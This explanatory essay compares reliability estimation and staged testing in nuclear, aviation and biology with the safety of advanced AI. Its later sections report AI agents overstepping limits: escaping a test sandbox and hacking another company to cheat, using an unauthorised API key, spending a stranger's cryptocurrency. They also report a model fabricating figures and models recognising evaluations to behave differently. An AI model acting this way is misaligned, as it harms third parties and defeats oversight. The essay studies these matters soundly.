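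Civil aviation sets a much harder standard of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for its most critical systems. To demonstrate this by testing, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. The standard is reasonable for a large fleet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even if a system met it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has several critical systems.

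The same year, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli ruled out the obvious shortcuts in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would wait 114 years on average to see one failure, and they could rarely afford more than ten copies of such equipment.

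Another shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears, plot how quickly the failure rate falls, and extend the line. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. In one of them, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed the first few bugs. On that trend, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the standard, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because testers tend to find the bugs that cause frequent failures first, leaving those that rarely cause any. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

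Engineers could instead have three teams write the program separately and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion. But Nancy Leveson, who later developed STPA, and John Knight ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence predicts, because some inputs are difficult for everyone. Butler and Finelli show that ordinary testing can miss these shared failures. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably produce no joint failure, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

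Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar limit by considering how confident a tester should be. Someone who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for *t*₀ hours without failure should give it a probability of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) of running for another *t* hours without failure. After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of running for another 1,000 but only about a one in 1,000 chance of running for another million. Anyone more confident than this must be relying on something other than the test. A good record with earlier products adds only a little confidence. If a company's methods have succeeded ten times out of ten, the same kind of reasoning gives an 11 in 12 chance of success next time.

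### Evidence from the design

Engineers trust bridges without collapsing thousands of them, because they know how the bridges are built. The best reply to these calculations is that software can earn trust in the same way. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends that developers begin with explicit claims about what the system can be relied on to do, since no system is dependable in every respect. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, want engineers to choose designs they will be able to analyse, with few interacting parts and simple ways for those parts to affect one another. (Butler is the same NASA researcher, so he did not regard the failure of statistics as the end of the matter.)

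A *formal proof* shows mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every possible input, including inputs that testers would not think to try.

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini raised two objections to relying on proof. A proof can contain mistakes, though they expected better tools to help. More seriously, a proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Engineers could have proved that the Mars Polar Lander's software met its requirements and still lost the spacecraft, because the requirements left out the false landing signal. A bridge builder can make up for an imperfect description by using thicker steel, but software has no general equivalent, because a tiny change in the input can produce a completely different result.

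They gave the reply more weight in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), 20 years after the original paper. Proofs and careful design are evidence that a program has no dangerous faults at all, rather than evidence for a particular failure rate. If an assessor is justifiably 95% confident that the software is perfect, there is at least a 95% chance that it will never cause an accident, whether the fleet flies a million hours or a billion. But the assessor needs grounds for that confidence, and Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

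Cheaper computing had also made much longer simulated tests possible. More of the doubt was then about whether the simulator was realistic and whether the program checking the answers was correct. The limits therefore depend on the system and the evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini denied that they had set a fixed limit for all software. If a system can't be shown to meet its requirement, they thought society should openly accept less certainty, set a lower requirement at first, or not use the system.

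### Putting a price on AI-assisted cyberattacks

Researchers have begun to apply this kind of calculation to AI. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) acknowledges that many AI risks have no precedent, so early estimates must rely heavily on expert judgement, as some nuclear estimates do. Later that year, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) modelled nine kinds of attack, from simple phishing to espionage by governments.

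Each model estimates annual damage by multiplying four quantities. In an invented example, 100 criminal groups that each make 50 attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $200,000 of damage per success would do $20 million of damage in total. If AI let each group make 75 attempts and raised the success rate to 3%, the total would rise to $45 million. To estimate the chance of success, Murray and colleagues divided attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics, and assumed that an attacker must succeed at every step included in the model.

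They first estimated each quantity for attackers without AI, from published incidents and expert review. They then asked how it would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular problems in two tests, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software vulnerabilities. The second step has the least evidence behind it, because no data connect a score on either test to the number of successful crimes.

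Nine cybersecurity experts made the estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. They gave their best guesses and plausible ranges, discussed them, and estimated again. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value without AI, and another gave the same answer however capable the AI was. A single model could require 50 estimates from each person, so Murray and colleagues had a language model play five invented experts for the other eight scenarios.

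In the ransomware scenario, the language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often much lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, so the experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the model's.

With the AI available in October 2025, the calculated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The language model's explanation for the falls was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues think this accounts for part of the reduction, but they also found that the language model's ranges were narrower than those in the original estimates, which removed some of the rare, very expensive outcomes that had raised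 the average. Some of the apparent reduction may therefore come from how the estimates were made.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. The models assume that attackers can get past an AI's safeguards, and they don't include improvements in defence. They also handle rare catastrophes poorly and can't include kinds of attack that nobody has thought of.

### Why the method breaks down for loss of control

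Carlucci and colleagues considered the same procedure for an AI developer losing control of its own coding agents, and concluded that every stage fails. No established method divides loss of control into steps that an analyst could measure, as MITRE ATT&CK does for cyberattacks. No catastrophic cases have occurred from which to estimate a starting rate. Tests of *propensity*, a model's inclination to behave in some harmful way, are too immature to supply the missing probabilities.

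A lack of catastrophes would not by itself rule out the method, which is designed to estimate the probability of events that have rarely or never happened. Rasmussen's team could do this because pumps and valves had failed often enough for their failure rates to be estimated. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent would be how often it tries to do something its developer has forbidden, and how often each safeguard misses the attempt. Unlike a pump, however, a model might behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Developers also replace their models frequently, and one model's clean record is weak evidence about the next. Experts could still estimate probabilities, but without the component records of nuclear engineering or the history of attacks that Murray and colleagues used.

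### Whether a rough number is better than none

Some safety engineers would rather not use probabilities for design faults. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 2011 that practitioners they respected thought demanding such figures wasted resources and tempted people to deceive themselves. The history of WASH-1400 gives this view some support, because its figure was quoted more widely than its caveats and its error bounds were too narrow. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, told a workshop that the expensive analyses behind claims of very rare accidents are "so often wrong", though he did not attribute this to bad intentions.

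But refusing to calculate leaves people with estimates they haven't examined, such as the Shuttle managers' 1 in 100,000. Murray and colleagues argue that written numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. They also object to how AI developers use *capability thresholds*, levels of AI ability at which a company has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Nobody has measured how much risk those safeguards remove or determined whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which even a rough estimate of harm would at least address.

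Estimates have been more useful for comparing dangers than for deciding whether the total risk is acceptable. WASH-1400 correctly ranked small leaks high among the dangers, even though its overall figure was doubtful. Comparisons can also fail if the analyst has left something out or the inputs are mostly guesses, as in the eight cyber scenarios with no human estimates of AI's effect. The Lewis group advised against giving absolute probabilities without adequate data, but still recommended mapping how accidents could unfold and stating whatever bounds the evidence supports.

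An AI developer could follow this advice for parts of the problem. For example, it might plant 300 harmful code changes among the work its monitoring system checks. If the system caught all of them, the developer could be 95% confident that the system misses fewer than about 1 in 100 changes of that kind. This measurement would be useful, but it would reveal little about harmful changes that an agent had deliberately designed to look different.

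## Building in stages and revising the controls

Engineers who can't calculate a danger in advance can sometimes approach it in stages. They build a version small or weak enough that they could tolerate its failure, measure how it behaves, and use the measurements to predict what the next version will do. They continue only if the next version behaves as predicted. As they go, they revise the safeguards, strengthening some and dropping those that prove unnecessary.

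The builders of the first nuclear reactor worked this way in Chicago in 1942, and biologists followed a looser version with recombinant DNA in the 1970s. AI developers do something similar when they test each new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, though they have much less to measure.

### Approaching a chain reaction

A neutron that splits a uranium nucleus releases more neutrons, which may split more nuclei. Physicists use *k* for the average number of neutrons in one generation per neutron in the generation before. At *k* = 1 the reaction sustains itself, and the assembly is *critical*. Below 1 every chain dies out, but not immediately. One neutron from an outside source leads to *k* neutrons, then *k*², then *k*³, so the source is multiplied by

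M = 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

The Department of Energy's *Effect Of Reactivity Changes On Subcritical Multiplication*, part of a training handbook, gives the example of a source that emits 1,000 neutrons a second. The neutron level is 2,500 a second when *k* is 0.6 and 71,400 when *k* is 0.986. A count that shoots up like this is hard to extrapolate, but its reciprocal is easy:

| *k* | M | 1/M |
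|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 |

An experimenter can plot 1/M against the amount of uranium, extend the line to zero, and read off the critical size while the assembly is still safely below it.

Enrico Fermi's group used a version of this method for Chicago Pile-1, a stack of graphite bricks and uranium lumps in a squash court under stadium stands. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) explains that the group left an indium foil near the centre of the pile every night and measured its radioactivity in the morning. The foil's activity would have grown with the size of the pile even if the material could never sustain a reaction, so they divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the activity to get a figure that falls to zero at the critical size, as 1/M does.

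The last column below uses Fermi's readings to show where a straight line through each row and the one above it would reach zero.

| Layers built | Foil activity (counts per minute) | Radius squared ÷ activity | Predicted critical layer |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | – |
| 29 | 221 | 229 | 49 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 49 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 53 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 56 |

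Fermi predicted that the pile would become critical at about layer 56, and the builders stopped at 57. The straight-line predictions became more accurate as the pile grew. The early ones erred on the safe side because the curve flattens as it falls, so a straight line puts the critical point too early. If the curve had steepened instead, the same method would have put it too late.

The calculations made before construction were less accurate. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, the pile became critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. The planned sphere would have had about 75 layers. Builders who trusted the plan and took no measurements could have built well past the critical size without knowing it.

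The physicists had prepared by building and testing 30 piles too small to sustain a reaction, according to an account published by the Nuclear Museum. In the three that Fermi's report describes in detail, they placed neutron sources near the bottom and measured how quickly the number of neutrons fell with height. From this they calculated what *k* would be in an infinitely large pile. The pile with one brand of graphite gave 1.03, the one with a purer brand gave 1.04, and the one with uranium metal in place of oxide gave 1.07. The full pile later showed that these values were too low by 0.003 or 0.004. This error mattered because the critical size depends on how far *k* exceeds 1, and that margin was only about 0.05.

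### Time to act

While the pile was growing, the builders kept strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, in slots through the graphite. Once a day they took the strips out to check how close the pile was to critical. Any one strip could keep the finished pile from sustaining a reaction.

They had several ways to stop the pile during its first run on 2 December 1942. Electrically powered catches held two safety rods outside the pile. If any of three separate detectors measured a neutron intensity above a set limit, or if the current failed, the catches released and weights pulled the rods in within about two seconds. Walter Zinn operated another rod by hand, and Argonne National Laboratory records that Norman Hilberry stood by with an axe to cut a rope if necessary. Three more men were ready to pour a cadmium solution over the pile.

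All these devices absorbed neutrons, but they did not all depend on the same equipment. The liquid didn't need slots, while the rods all needed straight ones. The pile rested on a timber frame that might warp, so the builders put solid graphite instead of wood under the part with the slots.

The operators also had time to react because of *delayed neutrons*. More than 99% of the neutrons from fission appear almost instantly, but the rest emerge seconds later, some after a minute or more. With all the cadmium out, *k* was about 1.0006 and the intensity doubled roughly once a minute. Without the delayed neutrons, each generation would have lasted around a thousandth of a second, and the intensity would have doubled in about one second, before the safety rods were fully in. This protection works only while *k* exceeds 1 by less than the delayed share, about 0.0065 for uranium-235. The builders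 kept the excess to about a tenth of that by stopping one layer past the critical point.

At 11:35 that morning, a safety rod slammed into the pile because someone had set its limit too low, according to the University of Chicago Magazine. The group went to lunch and resumed in the afternoon. Because a false alarm disrupted their work very little, they could use sensitive alarms.

They also raised the power in stages, to about half a watt on the first day and 200 watts ten days later. They stopped there because the pile had no shielding and they were concerned about radiation outside the building. The pile also had no containment building, so the surrounding city's safety depended on the measurements, the shutdown devices and the physicists' understanding of delayed neutrons.

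Running the pile then showed the group which controls the next one would need. They had prepared an elaborate system because they didn't know how the pile would behave, and found that they could simplify it. One person could hold the intensity steady by moving a rod a centimetre or two now and then, so they rarely used the automatic regulator. They also found that the jolt of the safety rods could disturb the settings of the regulating rods, so stiffer supports were needed. Both findings concerned how the parts and people worked together, which would have been hard to work out on paper.

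### Recombinant DNA

By the early 1970s, biologists could join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. Biochemists were doing much of the work, and *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* notes that they had less experience managing biological risks than microbiologists. In 1974, Paul Berg and other leading researchers called for a voluntary halt to some experiments until an international meeting could consider the dangers.

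The biologists could not find out whether the experiments were dangerous without doing some of them. *Trust in Science* quotes Philippe Kourilsky, who attended the meeting, describing benefits and hazards as "locked up in concentric circles of ignorance".

A conference on recombinant DNA took place at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that scientists build containment into the design of each experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk. The participants knew that these estimates would be rough. According to *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms*, they expected to rely on intuition at first and revise the containment levels as knowledge improved.

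The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the principles into guidelines in June 1976. Physical containment had four levels, from ordinary good laboratory practice to sealed rooms with airlocks. Biological containment had three levels, based on how poorly the bacteria survived outside the laboratory. At the middle level, no more than one bacterium in 100 million could preserve the foreign DNA outside special laboratory conditions. Researchers could sometimes use a less secure laboratory if their bacteria were more thoroughly disabled. The guidelines banned some work, including cloning genes for potent toxins and deliberately releasing modified organisms.

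NASA's lunar quarantine had depended on cabinets and gloves, and the gloves sometimes tore. Weakened bacteria made such leaks more tolerable because any that escaped would probably die.

Researchers then tested some of the feared hazards. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists concluded that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ by accident. Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues at the NIH put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice. Mice that swallowed the bacteria did not become infected. Some preparations with two joined copies of the viral DNA did infect mice when injected, though much less readily than the virus itself. Most biologists found the results reassuring, but critics pointed out that joining the DNA had created a new route of infection.

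The NIH relaxed its guidelines substantially in 1979 and several more times in the following years. By the early 1980s, most experiments needed little more than ordinary good practice.

The biologists had no measurement like Fermi's falling figure. They tested particular fears one at a time, and a good result with one virus in one strain of bacteria showed little about a different microbe. But they started with strict controls and relaxed them after collecting evidence. If they had started with weak controls, they might have learned from an outbreak that they needed stricter ones.

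### Who set the levels

Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, point out that individual scientists organised Asilomar, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into effect a month later, was a treaty between states. Many of the people estimating the risk at Asilomar understood the work better than anyone, but they also wanted to get back to their experiments, which gave them a reason to find an acceptable way to continue.

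According to *Asilomar Goes Underground*, the meeting focused on the conditions under which research should proceed and paid little attention to whether it should happen at all. Some scientists who did not attend disagreed with that aim. The organisers also left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. The resulting NIH guidelines were binding on NIH-funded researchers but voluntary for private companies. The city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, began considering its own rules, treating the laboratories as a matter of local public health.

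European governments had to choose between the American and British guidelines. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts how advisers at the European Molecular Biology Organization compared the two in detail, then left each country to decide. The European Science Foundation recommended the British approach in autumn 1976. The United States and Britain were both trying to match containment to the same uncertain risks, and their two defensible answers show how much depended on judgement.

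### Proving a new kind of reactor

American regulators now require evidence for new safety features before they license a commercial reactor (Code of Federal Regulations, 10 CFR 50.43(e), *Additional standards and provisions affecting class 103 licenses and certifications*). The rule covers designs that differ significantly from the water-cooled reactors licensed before 1997, or that use new ways to keep the plant safe, such as cooling that works without pumps.

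An applicant can satisfy the rule in two ways. The first is to demonstrate each safety feature's performance through analysis, tests, experience or a combination of them. The applicant must also show that the features work acceptably together, and have enough data to check its computer models across normal operation, disturbances and specified accidents. The second is to test a prototype plant over the same range of conditions, in which case the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can impose extra requirements on the prototype's location, operation and safety equipment.

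The Code of Federal Regulations defines a prototype under this rule as similar to the planned design in all features and size, possibly with additional protection during testing. Building at full size avoids the problem with the Idaho emergency-cooling tests, whose model core was too small to show what a power reactor would do. But an accident in a full-sized prototype can be as severe as one in the planned reactor, so regulators have to limit the harm by choosing a remote site or adding barriers.

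A newer set of rules, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reports that the NRC finished the rules more than a year before the legal deadline. Applicants can use either Part 53 or the older rules.

Part 53 also accepts analysis, tests, prototypes and operating experience. Its text in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), bars applicants from relying on a single safety feature, human action or procedure, "no matter how robust", for accidents outside the design basis. Applicants must also prepare a concept of operations and decide which safety functions people will perform and which machines will. Once the plant is licensed, its owner must update the risk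 analysis at least every five years to reflect changes and performance data.

Some developers are now working through the early stages. Power Magazine's *Antares Mark-0 Becomes First Advanced Nuclear Reactor to Achieve Criticality* (2026) reports that Antares ran an electrically heated prototype at full thermal power for more than six months, then sustained a chain reaction in Idaho in June 2026 at almost no power. The company plans to produce electricity next. The electrical prototype tests heat removal without a nuclear reaction. The low-power test checks the physics models, the shape of the core and the control rods without needing coolant flow, according to New Atlas' *Modular next-gen US nuclear reactor goes critical* (2026). Neither test can show how the reaction and the cooling affect each other, so the reactor will still face new conditions when it runs at real power.

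The government programme behind this test aimed to bring at least three reactors to criticality by 4 July 2026, and the Department of Energy (2026) announced a fourth before that date. A deadline can speed up useful testing, but it also gives engineers a reason to continue when a result surprises them.

Later in 2026, the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies use data from such government programmes in commercial licence applications. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that applicants must identify any differences in design, site or hazards between the test reactor and the commercial plant. Guidance for these applications took effect on 23 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026).

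Any staged approach uses earlier results, but someone has to check that they still apply. Critics quoted in FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* worried that some data might be classified and that military reactors may work to different risk limits. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently. Commissioner Bradley Crowell had told Congress in May that the agency was losing its most experienced staff. The NRC needs experts who can recognise when to use its legal power to refuse a licence.

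### Conditions for building in stages

The Chicago and recombinant DNA cases suggest four conditions for approaching a danger gradually. Chicago met them far more fully.

| Condition | Chicago Pile-1 | Recombinant DNA |
|---|---|---|
| A known quantity to measure | Neutron counts tracked *k* | No single measure of danger; experts judged the risk and tested particular fears |
| Smooth change between steps | Each layer raised *k* slightly | Uncertain, since a single gene might matter a great deal |
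| Bounded harm at each step | Cadmium in place during construction, very low power at first | Weakened bacteria, secure laboratories, some experiments banned |
| Authority to stop | Operators could act within seconds | Researchers agreed to pause; the NIH could withhold money |

The leading AI developers have adopted part of this approach by tying stronger safeguards to capability thresholds. Anthropic, for example, has a lower threshold for help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon and a higher one for novel weapons. In September 2026, it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, according to the model's system card. In November, it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Matching safeguards to estimated danger closely resembles what the Asilomar participants recommended.

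### Measuring AI's next step

Fermi used foils to measure the chain reaction itself, and he knew from theory that it would become self-sustaining at *k* = 1. An AI developer measures performance on tests, and someone then has to judge what score would indicate that a model could enable a user to build a weapon, or that an agent could escape its overseers. The threshold is the company's definition of an unacceptable ability, and no theory connects a particular score to a particular amount of harm. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

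Test scores can also rise very quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, in March 2026. People could solve all the environments, while leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, and ARC Prize verified the result. A developer in March would have had almost nothing to extrapolate from, because a line through several scores near zero doesn't show when they will rise.

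GPT-6.2 Astra got its perfect score with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but scored 70.3% on the standard setup. A developer that tests a model only on the standard setup may underestimate how well it will perform once users have built better tools around it. The Chicago group, by contrast, measured the same pile they were about to operate.

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure danger, and its scores don't prove that AI ability jumped. Models released between March and November may have improved fairly evenly, with the test registering the gains only once the models were good enough. Neutron counts also climb steeply near the critical point, but their reciprocal changes steadily. AI researchers might find a similarly steady measure, but they would also need to know which value was dangerous.

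The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's November judgement about biological weapons but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in capability before it happened. The two positions are compatible because a test can correctly show that today's model falls short of a threshold without showing how far the next model will exceed it.

### The stage before release

Developers can limit the harm from public use by releasing a model to a few customers, watching for misuse, and then widening access. If the model runs on their own computers, they can also withdraw it. Staging works reasonably well for harms that build up over many users and conversations, but it works badly if the developer publishes the model's *weights* (the numbers that make it run), because other people can keep their copies.

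But a threshold that a company applies only at public release can't limit what happens before then, and release is rarely the first time anyone uses a model. The developer's own staff and software agents may already be using it to write code and run experiments, sometimes before outside testers have finished, as happened at OpenAI. In November 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests.

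A developer could apply the Chicago approach inside the company by first running a new model in a sandbox with no network access, then giving it a few low-risk tasks, and letting it change important code only after it had behaved as predicted at each earlier stage. The harm at each stage would still depend on the sandbox and the monitoring, which the developer would have to test separately, and on how fast the model acted. Delayed neutrons gave Fermi's operators minutes to respond, but a coding agent may finish a harmful change before a warning reaches anyone. Carlucci and colleagues therefore propose slowing the agent down.

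The authority to stop is also less certain. A false alarm in Chicago delayed work by a few hours at most, while an AI company that pauses may lose customers and fall behind its competitors. The company usually sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean, so it has the same conflict of interest as the biologists at Asilomar. Carlucci and colleagues couldn't tell from public documents who at a typical developer would withdraw a model already in use.

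Developers could borrow one part of the Chicago method without much effort. Before training a model, a company could write down the score it expects on each test of dangerous abilities and give the predictions to an outside auditor. If the model scored far higher than predicted, the company would have to explain the difference before using it widely or training a larger one. Fermi's group could safely add another layer partly because they had predicted the effect of the last one almost correctly. A developer that is repeatedly surprised by its own models doesn't have that evidence of safety, even if every model so far has stayed below the threshold.

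## Whether these methods carry over to advanced AI

Sceptics give several reasons why methods from reactors, rockets and air traffic control might fail on advanced AI. Two of them are clear from a comparison with Fermi's group, which knew from theory what to measure and worked with uranium, which splits the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. Developers of advanced AI can't count on having such a theory, or on a system behaving the same way when it is being tested. Most of the sceptics' objections seriously weaken the case for one or two methods but barely affect the rest.

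### No agreed quantity to limit

A reactor engineer can start from the heat in the cooling water or the iodine in the fuel, but nobody has found an equivalent for an AI model. Computing power is easy to measure, but developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount, and test scores can stay near zero and then jump. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, OpenAI recently suggested tracking the *perplexity* of its base models, which measures how badly a model predicts text before further training. Perplexity tends to fall smoothly as models grow, so it may be steadier than test scores, but no theory predicts the perplexity at which a model could take over a company's servers.

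Developers don't need a theory of intelligence to limit what a model can reach. They can limit the money in an agent's account, the passwords it holds, the machines it can contact and the number of code changes it can make in an hour. STPA doesn't need a measure of ability either, because it starts from losses and control actions.

These limits are mostly software, though, and a capable model may find a way past them. In July 2026, several OpenAI models did so during tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI reports that they communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, gained internet access and entered other organisations' systems. One victim was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes this as the first publicly known case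 of AI models escaping an isolated test environment and hacking another company, which they did to cheat on the test.

A developer has to test a sandbox again for each stronger model, and can't assume that it still limits the worst possible accident. The same was true of containment buildings as reactor cores grew larger.

### A system without a fixed job

Fleming and Leveson could find a conflict between two of a controller's duties because a document listed them. A general-purpose model's uses are harder to list, since it may write a wedding speech, a tax program and a hacking tool. Safety engineers normally assess a system for a stated use in stated conditions. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had led a hazard analysis of OpenAI's early coding model Codex, addressed this difficulty in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). She proposed defining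 an *operational design domain* for an AI system's intended use, a concept borrowed from automated driving, where it describes the roads, weather and speeds a vehicle can handle.

Carlucci and colleagues did something similar by studying a coding agent inside one kind of company. But a model given a narrow task doesn't always stay within it. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes a model that had to find earnings figures for a California county. It came across an exposed API key, a kind of password for software, and used it without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up. An analyst writing a concept of operations for answering questions about statistics would be unlikely to anticipate that the model might use someone else's API key.

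A safety constraint handles this better than a list of tasks. "The agent must never use a credential that nobody gave it" covers the API key. It also covers a model that paid from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet to finish a task, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. That model considered whether it had permission, then reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned". A constraint gives little protection if the agent can interpret it, so someone has to enforce it from outside, for example by blocking all payments from the test environment.

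### Analyses that go out of date

In late July 2026, AI agents attacked real people during a hacking test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that examines new models. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues investigated the causes in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They built 100 simulated hacking challenges and measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone unconnected to the challenge.

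The rates rose at OpenAI from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra, but fell at Anthropic from 60% for Claude Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. A forecast based on the previous version's rate would have been badly wrong.

The investigation came out about three months after the incident. By mid-November, Anthropic had published its safety findings on Mythos 5.2, which the investigation hadn't covered. By contrast, a nuclear plant runs for decades on much the same design, so its owner can keep the plant's risk analysis current by updating it every five years.

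Analysis of the organisation goes out of date more slowly. For example, a rule that one named person can always withdraw a model applies equally to Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. Analysts can also automate some of the work. AISI generated its 100 scenarios with software and had another AI model run them, so it can quickly test a new model on the same scenarios. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns that a test environment realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

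### No second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think step-by-step engineering would fail for superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems through training and can't choose the systems' goals precisely. Developers can study and correct an AI that is too weak to overpower humanity, but they argue that every safeguard will get its first true test on the first AI with a real chance of doing so, when failure is fatal. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to space probes, which engineers can't fetch back for repair, and to nuclear reactors and computer security. They call for an international halt to the race toward superintelligence.

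Anyone who builds in stages has to know the last stage at which a failure would be survivable, and no measurement of today's models shows which stage that is. This is the strongest objection to building in stages and to learning from accidents, as NASA did with the Shuttle.

However, safety engineering does have methods for cases with no second attempt. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller looked for a physical limit that would stop a nuclear explosion from igniting the atmosphere, and biologists who couldn't find a limit on the spread of mirror bacteria advised against making them. Yudkowsky and Soares give similar advice when they call for a halt to AI development, but other people dispute their premise that a single sharp transition lies ahead.

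In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how capable it is. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. They call societal resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks. Like David Collingridge's advice to favour decisions that people can still correct, resilience doesn't depend on predicting which failure comes first. But it does require society to survive that failure, and Yudkowsky and Soares deny that it would.

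The incidents of 2026 don't settle the question. People contained them and repaired much of the damage, but on either view we would expect that with AI agents no stronger than today's.

### When the model recognises the test

In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An *alignment evaluation* tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, often by giving it a chance to misbehave. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), gives the same figure. The figure doesn't show that the model was sure it was being evaluated, or that it acted differently as a result.

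Tests provide much less evidence if a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Normally, 300 trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 1 in 100 with 95% confidence. But if a model suspects a test in 96% of trials and always behaves well in those, only the other 12 trials provide evidence about how it behaves when it suspects nothing. Twelve trials without a failure rule out only a failure rate above about 22%. The tester would need 7,500 trials to lower that limit to 1 in 100, and the 300 or so in which the model suspected nothing would still have to resemble real use.

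AISI ran into this problem with its 100 simulated challenges. Mythos 5 reasoned about a possible alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while later Anthropic models, which behaved better, did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't tell whether the newer models were better aligned or better at recognising the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right.

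A model's suspicions can also make it look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its attacks may overstate what it would do to a real person. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, compared how well six models heeded warnings in a test and in similar moments of real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

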